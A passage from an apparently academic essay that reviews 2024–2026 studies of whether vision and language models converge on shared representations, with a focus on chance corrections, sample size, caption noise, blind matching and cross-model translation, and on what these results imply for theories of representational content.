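He and colleagues also compared alignment with people's judgements. They used a public dataset in which people chose the image they preferred from two generated by computer for the same written prompt. For every pairing of a vision model with a language model, the preferred images aligned better with the prompts than the rejected ones did. He and colleagues conclude that the models capture fine distinctions of meaning that people also make. Their evidence that the distinctions are fine is limited, because they computed one score for all the preferred images and another for all the rejected ones, which doesn't show that the preferred image in any particular pair would align better. People may also have preferred some images for being cleaner or more realistic, which could make them easier for a vision model to process regardless of the prompt.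 A second test found better alignment for captions that fit their images better, but it used CLIP's ratings of fit instead of human ones, so it compares the models with another model rather than with people.

Their most surprising result was that alignment rose when they averaged the vectors of several captions for the same picture. It increased with each added caption and levelled off at around ten. Averaging several generated images for one caption also helped, up to about seven images. Alignment did not rise this way when they shuffled the captions among the pictures. Each caption mentions some things and leaves out others, so averaging presumably cancels what is peculiar to one writer's wording and leaves something closer to what all the descriptions of the scene have in common.

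### What matched pairs can show

Agreement between a vision model and a language model cannot come from the quirks of one image collection, but it could come from the habits of the people who produce both kinds of training data. People photograph lighthouses on cliffs and also write about them there, so a network that learned only photographers' habits and another that learned only writers' habits would both place lighthouses near cliffs. The two networks would agree more as they became more skilled, and more still if the language network received a fuller caption. These predictions match the 2024 findings, but so do those of the explanation that both models represent the same world, so the findings do very little to favor either explanation. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement at the level of broad categories. Landau and Keren consider the evidence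 compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples, the matching of items comes from outside the networks, here from the people who captioned the pictures. Even a high score would therefore leave open whether the language model's structure alone connects its state for "lighthouse" with lighthouses, rather than with pictures of them or with the words that tend to appear near "lighthouse".

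## What remains after correcting for chance, model size and sample density

Alignment scores rise as models become more capable, but this is hard to interpret if scores can rise for reasons other than agreement. In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison of vision and language models to address this. They dispute one another's corrections, but most find that the two kinds of model agree on broad groupings and much less on finer distinctions.

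### How width and depth raise scores

Gröger and colleagues show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores between models can rise with the models' width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers), even if the models have nothing in common.

CKA sums the squared covariances between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, then divides by a measure of each model's own variation. For unrelated models each covariance is zero on average, but with a limited number of items it usually falls slightly above or below zero, and squaring makes every such deviation positive. If the units are independent and have a variance of 1, the expected sum for *n* items is *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two models' widths. For two models of width *d* that produce pure noise, the expected CKA score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With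 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for 192 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units, roughly the range of widths in the original comparison. Real networks have lower chance levels because their units vary together and so behave like a smaller number of independent units.

Width doesn't affect the nearest-neighbour score in this way. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), however many units the models have.

Depth matters because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 pairs, while models with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920, and the best of 1,920 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 288. The effect grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, *M*. Gröger and colleagues' upper limit on it is proportional to the square root of log *M*, so going from 288 to 1,920 pairs raises the limit by about 16 per cent. But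 deeper models are usually wider too, so their best score comes from a larger set of scores that are already too high.

### Shuffling the captions

To find out what a particular pair of models would score by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one. They use the same shuffle in every layer, compare all the layers again and keep the best score, just as in the real comparison. Many repetitions give the range of best scores that these two models produce when captions and pictures don't correspond. Shuffling leaves the width, depth and internal structure of both models unchanged. The threshold *τ* is the score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed, and the corrected score rescales whatever lies above it:

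*s*(corrected) = max((*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0)

The correction would reduce a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.20, and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 to 0.14. On random numbers, the corrected scores stayed at zero, and they still detected a shared signal when the researchers added one. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score did not remove the inflation.

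Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the original Wikipedia items. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability before and after the correction. Besides CKA, they tried the Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after one model's vectors are rotated to fit the other's as closely as possible.

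| Score | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

After correction, a version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment, so the models' distances didn't match even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, because models with identical geometry would also share their neighbours, but not vice versa.

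*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests how neighbours could match across models even when distances don't. It treats each representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item. If all good models detect the same attributes but weight them differently, items that share many attributes will be close in every model, but their exact distances will vary. The paper also disputes the explanation of the width effect, arguing that trained representations are too orderly for results about random numbers to apply. A wider space can keep more attribute directions nearly at right angles, which reduces interference between attributes, so wider models may really be more alike. This seems a fair objection to the calculation with random numbers but not to the correction, which uses the models' own vectors. Any real gain from width would raise the score for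 the true pairing above the scores for shuffled ones.

Landau and Keren see the corrected results as a practical form of Fodor's disjunction problem, since a larger model has more activations that might happen to correlate with any given property. A larger sample reduces these chance correlations, and shuffling reveals them. But Fodor's problem concerns correlations that aren't due to chance, such as those among dogs, pictures of dogs and the word "dog", and needs a different remedy. Shuffling separates a dog picture from its caption whichever of the three the models represent, so a score that remains after the correction is no reason to prefer one of them.

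### Whether global convergence is really absent

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The best real score and the best shuffled score can come from different pairs of layers. Chance-level CKA is highest in layers whose activity spreads over many directions. If a larger language model has one such layer, its threshold rises, even if the layer that best matches the vision model hasn't changed.

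The correction was tested on four families of language models, with each trend measured as the rank correlation between score and model size, averaged over vision models. It reduced the trend in centered kernel alignment (CKA) from 0.89 to −0.02 in the BLOOMZ family and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1. In the Pythia family, where CKA grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the CKA trend had the same direction before and after correction in all four families.

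Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, although their own results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. The direction of a trend can also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Without that step, both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score fell as models got larger in the middle layers of BLOOMZ.

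### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues varied the number of items in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be almost any vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer, and the same vehicle may then be the nearest neighbour in both models. Among millions, the two models may have different but equally sensible nearest neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

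They kept the original Wikipedia items as queries and looked for neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures from the web. These are the scores for DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. With 15 million items, a score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, but it means that, on average, fewer than one in a hundred of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The remaining matches were mostly near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

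The score did not fall when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of all items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, from about ten items out of 1,024 to 150,000 out of 15 million. The link with capability also depended on neighbourhood size. Among a million items, stronger language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2 on their ten nearest neighbours, but they did on their nearest 10,000. Koepke and colleagues infer that the original test measured coarse structure. In their view, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction and the "global" agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

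Shi and colleagues reply that holding *k* at ten while the sample grows makes the test finer, and that at least part of the drop follows from this. They measured the drop with nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. For the median pair of a vision model and a language model, the score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes imply that quadrupling the sample leaves very different shares of the score for different kinds of pair:

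| Models compared | Share of the score left when the sample quadruples |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of one language model | 99% |
| Two vision models | 75% |
| A vision model and a language model | 45% |
| Unrelated models (expected) | 25% |

This reply partly agrees with Koepke and colleagues, who also describe the fixed *k* as a test that becomes finer as the sample grows. A drop from 0.135 to 0.008 doesn't mean that the models have changed, and scores from samples of different sizes are comparable only if *k* grows with the sample. But the finer test can't fully explain the drop, because the score for two runs of the same language model barely fell under the same change of scale. A vision model and a language model therefore do arrange very similar items differently.

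### Ceilings for agreement

To judge how much agreement to expect, Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between models of the same modality as a ceiling. They compared DINOv2's representations of photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, with 12 language models' representations of the photographs' captions. Google's Gemini wrote the captions, which were up to 500 words long. Agreement between vision and language was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA, which ranks all the pairwise distances.

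The two measures give different results because vision and language models mainly share the large directions of variation, which dominate CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions in each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The smaller directions aren't just noise, because adding them made little difference to the agreement between models of the same modality.

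Missing information in the captions explains part of the gap, but longer captions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words, when alignment was still well below the ceiling. Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten* rather than one shared model of reality. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world of a particular kind of organism. A tick, for example, perceives mostly differences in temperature, and a bat perceives mostly echoes.

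Relative to the ceiling, vision and language models agreed about as well within classes as between class averages, so the figures don't divide neatly into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. Within single classes, where all the pictures show the same kind of thing, RSA between vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling. Between class averages it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Both results are closer to the ceiling than agreement over all the pictures at once. Most pairs in the full set combine pictures from different classes, so the low overall figure probably depends on how individual pictures differ from their class average, for instance a dog photographed on a boat.

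Herbst and colleagues also found that the shared structure occupies a small part of each model's space, but they estimated its size at about 100 dimensions rather than three. The difference may come from the measures used. Three directions can be enough to rank most distances roughly, but finding the ten nearest of a thousand items takes more detail. Stronger compression made the nearest-neighbour score collapse.

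### Better captions

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the link between alignment and capability extends to newer language models. They fitted a line to the models from the original study and used it to predict the alignment of newer models that beat the best original model on some benchmark. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average alignment for every model. For Hellaswag, the common-sense benchmark from the original paper, the line accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in alignment. Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning made no difference.

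Herbst and colleagues reply that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. On long human-written captions, they found a correlation with MMLU scores of 0.66, which Gröger and colleagues' correction didn't change. The correlation was still 0.59 when a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone can't be what matters. On another set of short, machine-written captions, it was only 0.26 and not significant. Herbst and colleagues have therefore answered the claim that the trend has flattened, at least for tests of general knowledge, but not the results from larger samples, because they also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items and so measured coarse agreement.

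Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats a caption as a noisy measurement of a scene, because a language model's vector reflects the wording as well as the scene. Several captions per picture make it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from each. Observed CKA is then a product:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the pictures × reliability of the captions

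Each reliability lies between 0 and 1. For the largest Pythia model on photographs, the corrected CKA is 0.672 and the captions' reliability is 0.606. The pictures' reliability is 1 because every vision model receives the same file, so the observed CKA is 0.672 × 0.606 = 0.407. Kutlu tested the method's predictions on 5,000 video clips, where a forecast from two captions per clip matched the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. On photographs the errors were larger, and their uncertainty range exceeded a limit Kutlu had set in advance.

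Noise of this kind can distort trends as well as lower scores. In the Pythia family, observed CKA on photographs fell from 0.438 for the smallest model to 0.407 for the largest, while corrected CKA rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672. The larger models' vectors varied more with the wording of the captions. On the video clips, Pythia's corrected CKA was flat across model sizes. A sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters had the highest observed score, mainly because its vectors changed little between captions of the same scene.

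The correction nearly closed the gap to the ceiling on photographs but left a large gap on video clips. On photographs, the largest Pythia model's CKA score with DINOv2 is 0.672, and the ceiling, which is DINOv2's score with the most similar vision model from a different family, is 0.679. On the video clips, the corresponding figures are 0.546 and 0.684. Koepke and colleagues found the smallest gap with CKA, so the result for photographs contradicts them less than it seems to. Averaging five captions raised Pythia's nearest-neighbour score on the photographs from 0.118 to 0.211, which still leaves almost four-fifths of the neighbours unshared.

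Kutlu also shows that same-modality scores are an uncertain ceiling for cross-modal scores. For the median pair of language models, observed CKA was 0.574 when both received the same caption of a photograph and 0.193 when they received different captions of it. Much of the apparent similarity therefore came from sharing an input, which a vision model and a language model never do. After correction for noise, however, the median pair reached 0.865, so language models' representations of scenes are closely aligned.

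The corrected score has a limitation that matters for content. As Kutlu notes, it estimates alignment with the caption that people would be expected to write, not with the scene itself. Averaging captions keeps whatever the writers have in common, so if everyone who describes a kitchen mentions the kettle and ignores the skirting board, the average does too.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes the word "local" in Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. Nearest-neighbour measures differ from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances. The paper adds a measure that is global, like CKA, but ignores exact distances. It links the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects every item with the smallest total length, and counts the links that the two trees share. After correction for chance, the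 overlap was significant in all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability.

The paper then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At the loosest setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 9 per cent, and the models kept 83 to 86 per cent of their agreement. At a setting ten times stricter, the same difference reduced the weight by about 60 per cent, and the models kept 35 to 39 per cent. At a hundred times stricter, they kept less than 6 per cent. The relationship between agreement and capability also weakened as the requirement tightened. The paper concludes that relational structure converges at both the local and the global scale, and that distances converge much less.

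Shi and colleagues' analysis makes the claim about the global scale look weak. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that the vision and language models shared. The new measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score for *k* = 1. Nearly all pairs of models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size among these links.

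They also tested a more charitable explanation of the mismatch in distances, that two models might rank all distances in the same order but stretch some ranges more than others. If so, a curve that always rises should convert one model's distances into the other's. Such a curve explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, so vision and language models differ in the order of distances and not only in their scale. In an example from *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), a vision model assigned two pictures a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Even CLIP models did only slightly better overall, and the paper suggests that the difference is inherent in the data.

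These studies disagree mostly about whether CKA still rises with size after a fair correction and whether stronger language models continue to align better. They agree more about the kind of structure that the models share. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) also describes this structure as mainly coarse, and one of its co-authors is Isola, who helped propose the platonic hypothesis.

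### Coarse agreement and coarse contents

If agreement between models could make the content of their states determinate, that content could be no finer than the agreement. For a photograph of a spaniel in a collection of a million, a vision model and a language model might share around 1,350 of their 10,000 nearest items, where chance would give 100. Most of the shared items would presumably be dogs or other animals. That could support the claim that the models' states stand for a dog, or at least an animal, rather than a vehicle, but not the claim that they stand for a spaniel looking to the left, because the models have almost nothing in common at that level of detail.

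A vision model's finer states may still have determinate content. Vision models represent fine detail in similar ways to one another, as do language models, and something other than agreement across modalities may settle what their states are about. For example, a vision model might have a determinate representation of a car's pose, and a language model of its make, but convergence between the two models would then not be the evidence that these contents are determinate.

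Convergence on broad categories can give only limited support to a representationalist theory of consciousness. On such a theory, the experience of seeing a ripe tomato represents a particular shade, not just some warm colour. Captions seldom specify shades that precisely, and agreement on broad categories doesn't show that models represent the same shade.

The problem of rival candidates remains even for coarse contents, and it is hardest there because things, pictures of them and words for them fall into much the same broad groups. The candidates can be told apart only by the details. Two pictures of cars can be alike because the camera was at the same angle, which has little to do with the cars, and two captions can be alike because their writers cared about the same make. The models' neighbours differ in these ways in Koepke and colleagues' example. If the example is typical, each model's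 fine structure follows the pictures or text it learned from more closely than the things these depict or describe.

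## Translating one model's representations into another's

The comparisons of pictures with captions all started from a known pairing, so a high score means that the two structures agree once their items are matched. Recovering the pairing from the structures alone is harder. When this succeeds, each item's place in one model must be distinctive enough to identify its counterpart in the other, which somewhat supports the idea that structure can rule out rival interpretations. Other studies fit a map between two models on known pairs and test it on new items, and some check whether a translated vector has the right effects inside the second model.

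### Matching pictures to words without captions

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match ten kinds of picture with their names. For each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. Their program received only the distances between classes in each model, with the language model's classes in an unknown order. It had to find the order *π* that makes the two sets of distances most alike, by minimising this sum over all pairs of classes:

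Σ (*X*(*i*, *j*) − *Y*(*π*(*i*), *π*(*j*)))²

Here *X* holds the vision model's distances and *Y* the language model's. Ten classes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Most of the 32 vision models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on one collection of photographs (CIFAR-10) and 100 per cent on another with the same ten classes (CINIC-10). A vision model's training method mattered more than its size, so the test gives little support to convergence as such. An order could also fit fairly well and still get most of the classes wrong. For one pair of models, random orders had an average mismatch of 1.81. A standard search method reduced this to 0.55 but named only 38 per cent of the classes correctly, while the best possible order, with a mismatch of 0.32, got all ten right.

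Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Schnaus and colleagues found sets of up to about 40 classes that their method could match well, but they had used the correct pairing to pick classes on which the models agreed. The results show that such sets exist but don't establish that the method would work on an arbitrary set.

They also built an image classifier without any labelled images. A program sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by their vectors, and the matching method then assigned a name to each cluster. The classifier was correct for 51.1 per cent of the photographs with one language model and 37.3 per cent with another. The researchers supplied the ten names, so the method did not have to establish that a match existed.

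Some of the shared structure needs no learning. In a separate test, alignment fell steadily as Schnaus and colleagues shuffled more of the correct pairs, as expected if the models agree. But they saw the same decline, at a lower level of alignment, when they replaced the vision model with a randomly weighted network or raw pixel values. They suggest that pictures of related things have similar colours, as when animals stand in green landscapes. Pictures of animals may therefore be grouped together partly because of the grass in the background.

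### Squares and irregular quadrilaterals

Suppose a vision model and a language model both place four items at the corners of a square. There are 24 ways to pair the corners of one square with those of the other. Eight of them preserve every distance, four by rotation (counting the one that moves nothing) and four by reflection. Only one of the eight can be correct, and the distances can't determine which. If both models instead place the items at the corners of the same quadrilateral, with six different distances between them, only one of the 24 pairings preserves every distance.

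An alignment score can't distinguish these cases, because it is computed with the correct pairing and would be perfect in both. Two models' representations can therefore match perfectly even though no item can be identified from either model's structure. Real representations are never exactly symmetric, but if they are nearly symmetric, small differences between the models can make a wrong pairing fit better than the right one. Schnaus and colleagues give symmetry as one reason blind matching may fail.

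Known pairs can break a symmetry. Identifying one corner of the square leaves two possible pairings, and identifying two neighbouring corners leaves only one. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' simulation of word learning, which used known pairs in this way. The learner already knew the words for some objects and had to match two new words to two new objects, using only their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests a more modest role for structure, which might fix the content of the remaining states if something else fixed the content of a few. The causal relations to the environment that Churchland added to his theory could fix those first few.

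### Translating between text models

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two models that each turn a passage of text into one vector. In blind matching, both models represent the same ten classes, whereas vec2vec learns from a million vectors from each model, and the two models' vectors come from different passages. Given the first model's vector for a new passage, vec2vec has to produce the vector that the second model would have given.

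The translator is itself a neural network, which converts both models' vectors into a common space and from there into the space of either model. Its training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

- A vector converted into the common space and back into its own model's space should come out unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
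- Translated vectors should be as similar to one another as the originals were.
- A second network, which learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.

None of these conditions requires knowing which vectors belong to the same text. For one pair of models, the share of correct translations fell from 91 per cent to zero when Jha and colleagues dropped either the condition about similarities or the one about round trips.

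Vectors translated by vec2vec had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. But the two models behind that figure were built on the same network, BERT, and their vectors already identified the right text every time without translation. For models built on different networks, the similarity was between 0.74 and 0.87. Cosine similarity is hard to interpret by itself, because for one pair a simpler method reached 0.85 while almost never finding the right text. A better measure is how often the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one. For models built on different networks, vec2vec achieved this for 82 to 100 per cent of texts, depending on the pair, and the simpler method for practically none.

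The translators were trained on Wikipedia passages and search queries. On medical records, translators between unrelated models found the right text only 1 to 60 per cent of the time. Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained a translator for two unrelated models 15 times from different starting weights, only three runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for two related models. They attribute the failures to their unstable training method, in which two networks compete. Near-symmetry could also cause such failures, if wrong translations meet the four conditions almost as well as the right one. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem using linear transformations.

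These results show that large collections of text vectors have a distinctive shape, which models with different architectures share. They provide less evidence about how those vectors relate to the world beyond the text. Jha and colleagues used translated vectors to recover some of what was said in up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails. They also translated a text model's vectors for captions into the space of CLIP, where the right photograph was among the closest 16 of 5,000 for 23 per cent of captions. However, the link to pictures came from CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with captions.

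### Pictures, words and known pairs

Unlike these studies, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used known pairs of pictures and words. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for its photographs and, separately, a language model's vectors for its name in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of the concepts to calculate the rotation that best aligns the picture vectors with the word vectors. They then rotated the picture vectors of the remaining concepts and looked for the correct name among 79,059 words. They left out every category on which the vision models had trained.

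With the best pairs of models, the correct name was among the nearest 100 words for about 64 per cent of concepts, and among the nearest ten for up to a fifth. A rotation fitted to shuffled words put the correct name in the nearest 100 about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a comparison that represented each word only by its length and frequency reached 0.6 per cent. Larger language models did better within each family. Since a rotation cannot stretch or bend a space, its success on new concepts means that the two similarity structures are partly the same. Ramidi and Scharp argue more generally that the simpler the map that works, the closer the two structures must already have been.

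Li and colleagues say that a region of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings, so their result fits the coarse agreement found by other methods. The result also shows that the structure reflects the words themselves as well as their meanings. The nearest words for pictures of the royal palm include "coconut palm" and "palm tree", but also "palazzo", "palatinate" and "paladins", which are related to palms only by spelling.

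They conclude that vision and language models must both model the world, because the world is the only source of bias the two share. This seems premature, because human categories are a second shared source, at least for the strongest results. The vision models that matched the language models best, the ResNets, had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, and the models that had learned without labels matched worst.

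### Measuring ambiguity from internal relations

Lässig's measure of ambiguity, the conditional entropy *H*(*I*|*R*), quantifies uniqueness. The distances in the square alone allow eight equally good pairings, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It is zero for the irregular quadrilateral, whose distances allow only one pairing.

Lässig tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit. He calculated how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of these neurons, recorded the results in a ten-by-ten table, and then shuffled the neurons. To identify them again, he averaged the tables of five networks in which he knew each neuron's digit, and tried all 3,628,800 orders to find the one that brought a new network's table closest to the average.

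| Networks | Neurons identified |
|---|---|
| Trained with dropout | 100% |
| Standard training | 38% |
| Untrained | 12% |
| Chance | 10% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step of training, here a fifth of the hidden ones. It hardly changed how well the networks classified digits. Lässig suggests that it forces neurons for similar digits to rely on the same features, which makes the pattern of similarities more distinctive. When he used only two of the ten neurons, identification was no better than guessing, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, but it improved with each neuron he added. The method also worked when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes.

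A perfect score means that uncertainty among the ten digits fell from about 3.3 bits to zero. Uncertainty about content can remain, because the method assumes that each neuron stands for a digit and doesn't test whether it stands for the number three, the written numeral or a certain curve of ink. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity within a known context. He thinks this is a practical limit, because a separate program could tell from the similarities alone, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But that program also chose from options he had given it.

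Another objection is that the reference table is an external key, like the rules for decoding an image file. Lässig replies that file formats are arbitrary conventions, whereas his method discovers a pattern that the networks already share. He is right about the pattern, but the labels are still arbitrary. If the neurons in the five reference networks had been labeled with the names of ten musical notes, the method would have assigned those names to new networks with the same confidence.

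The effect of dropout raises another problem for the view that internal relations alone determine content. On that view, the neuron for "3" in a standard network would have less definite content than its counterpart in a dropout network, even though the two respond to nearly the same images and produce the same answers. Someone who thinks that content depends on what activates a neuron, or on how the network uses it, would see no such difference. The score of 38 per cent may also reflect variation between standard networks rather than near-symmetry within each one.

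### Joining parts of two networks

A translation can accurately preserve information that the second model doesn't use. Model stitching was an early way to test for use. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) describes it as combining layers from different models into a new one. A researcher runs an image through the first layers of network A, passes the result through a small trained converter and feeds it into the later layers of network B. If the hybrid classifies images about as well as B does, A's early layers supply information that B's later layers can use. Bansal and colleagues compared vision networks this way in 2021. In a later experiment that Li and colleagues mention, Merullo and colleagues used a linear map to turn a vision model's output into a prompt for a language model, which produced relevant captions.

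The converter's training makes these results hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that the usual training goals can be too easy to meet, because the converter can exploit irregularities in how B makes decisions. It may learn to make B give the right answers without reproducing anything like B's normal states. One safeguard is to stitch a network with random weights onto B as well, which shows how much the converter can achieve by itself. A converter restricted to rotation is less able to exploit B in this way, because it must preserve all the distances among the vectors.

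### Changing what a model reports seeing

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used a rotation to carry word vectors from language models that had learned only from text into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Their vectors differ from those in the earlier studies. For each word, they worked out which change to a layer's activity would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later:

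*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

Here *u* is the list of weights the model uses to score the word at its output, and *J* describes how small changes at the chosen layer affect the final layer, averaged over many inputs. The vector *v* therefore represents what a state leads to, unlike an ordinary activation vector, which is the result of processing an input. Measuring the similarity between the *v* vectors for different words is a way to compare the words by their effects.

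Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on 1,446 words that both models have, and tested it on 12 kinds of object not among those words. For example, they subtracted the language model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog. When they asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL output "elephant".

They then put two photographs of dogs side by side and changed the representation of only one half. Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92 per cent of tests. The figure was 90 per cent with a real photograph of the new object in that half, and zero with a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs.

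To test whether the vector was simply making the model more likely to produce the word "elephant", Murphy and Brostow asked questions that don't name the object, such as whether it is alive or has wheels. When the old and new objects had different correct answers, Qwen3-VL gave the answer for the new one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the vector. Writing the new object's name in the question instead of adding the vector raised the rate from 6 per cent to only between 17 and 21 per cent. The effect also depended on the picture. The same vector made the model name the new object in only 38 per cent of photographs of something unrelated, and in 26 per cent of plain grey images.

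Simple word statistics account for some of this. GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur near one another, also worked when rotated into Qwen3-VL:

| Vector added to the whole picture | New object named |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own | 99% |
| Rotated from a language model | 87% |
| Rotated from a language model, limited to 300 dimensions | 74% |
| Rotated GloVe vector, 300 dimensions | 51% |

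With the same number of dimensions, word counts do about two-thirds as well as the language models' vectors. Murphy and Brostow measured a CKA of 0.78 between language models' vectors, and removing what co-occurrence counts and GloVe could predict lowered it only to 0.72. This is good evidence that the agreement goes beyond simple co-occurrence, but it could still come from text, because language models learn far more about text than which words appear together.

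Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain why its picture states fit a language model's words. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. A rotated word vector still raised the right category's score, but only 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vector did. In the other direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20 per cent. Two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers' scores was common to closely related categories, so this transfer was mostly coarse.

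It also seems to depend on human categories. The classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 named kinds, although they received the names only as numbers. Murphy and Brostow also tested models from the DINO family, which learn from photographs without labels, by training a simple classifier on top. The resulting vectors agreed with language models less well than those from a version with randomised layers, although the DINO models' ordinary activations did agree with the language models. So vision models trained without labels can arrange things much as language models do without sharing the structure of effects that the rotation relies on.

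### From one model to another, but not to the world

Ordinary alignment scores could reflect structure that neither model uses. The rotation study is less open to this objection, because later layers of Qwen3-VL processed the added vector much as they would a picture of an elephant in that place. This comes closer to the strictest notion of representation in Baker and colleagues' review, which requires a system to use the information it carries. However, adding a vector from outside doesn't show that Qwen3-VL normally enters the same state when given a picture of an elephant. When Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on the same 512 words, ordinary activations changed the reported object in 41 per cent of tests, compared with 80 per cent for the vectors based on effects.

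A successful translation also makes the match between two models less arbitrary. If only one pairing of their states preserves the structure, or if a rotation fitted on some words works for others, nobody has to stipulate which state corresponds to which. But the translation only matches one model's states to another's. Someone with a perfect dictionary between two languages they don't know could translate every sentence without learning what any of them is about. Newman's objection also suggests that a third set of things might fit the same structure.

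In the rotation study, the link to animals comes from English. The researchers paired the two models' vectors for the same word, and English speakers use "elephant" for elephants. If the language model's state were indeterminate between elephants and the word's role in text, a faithful translation could leave Qwen3-VL's state equally indeterminate. The questions about legs and wheels make it less plausible that Qwen3-VL's state stands only for a word. They don't help decide between elephants and elephant-like images, because every test used photographs, and "Does the thing in the picture have legs?" has the same answer on either interpretation.

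## Proofs that training leads to a shared representation

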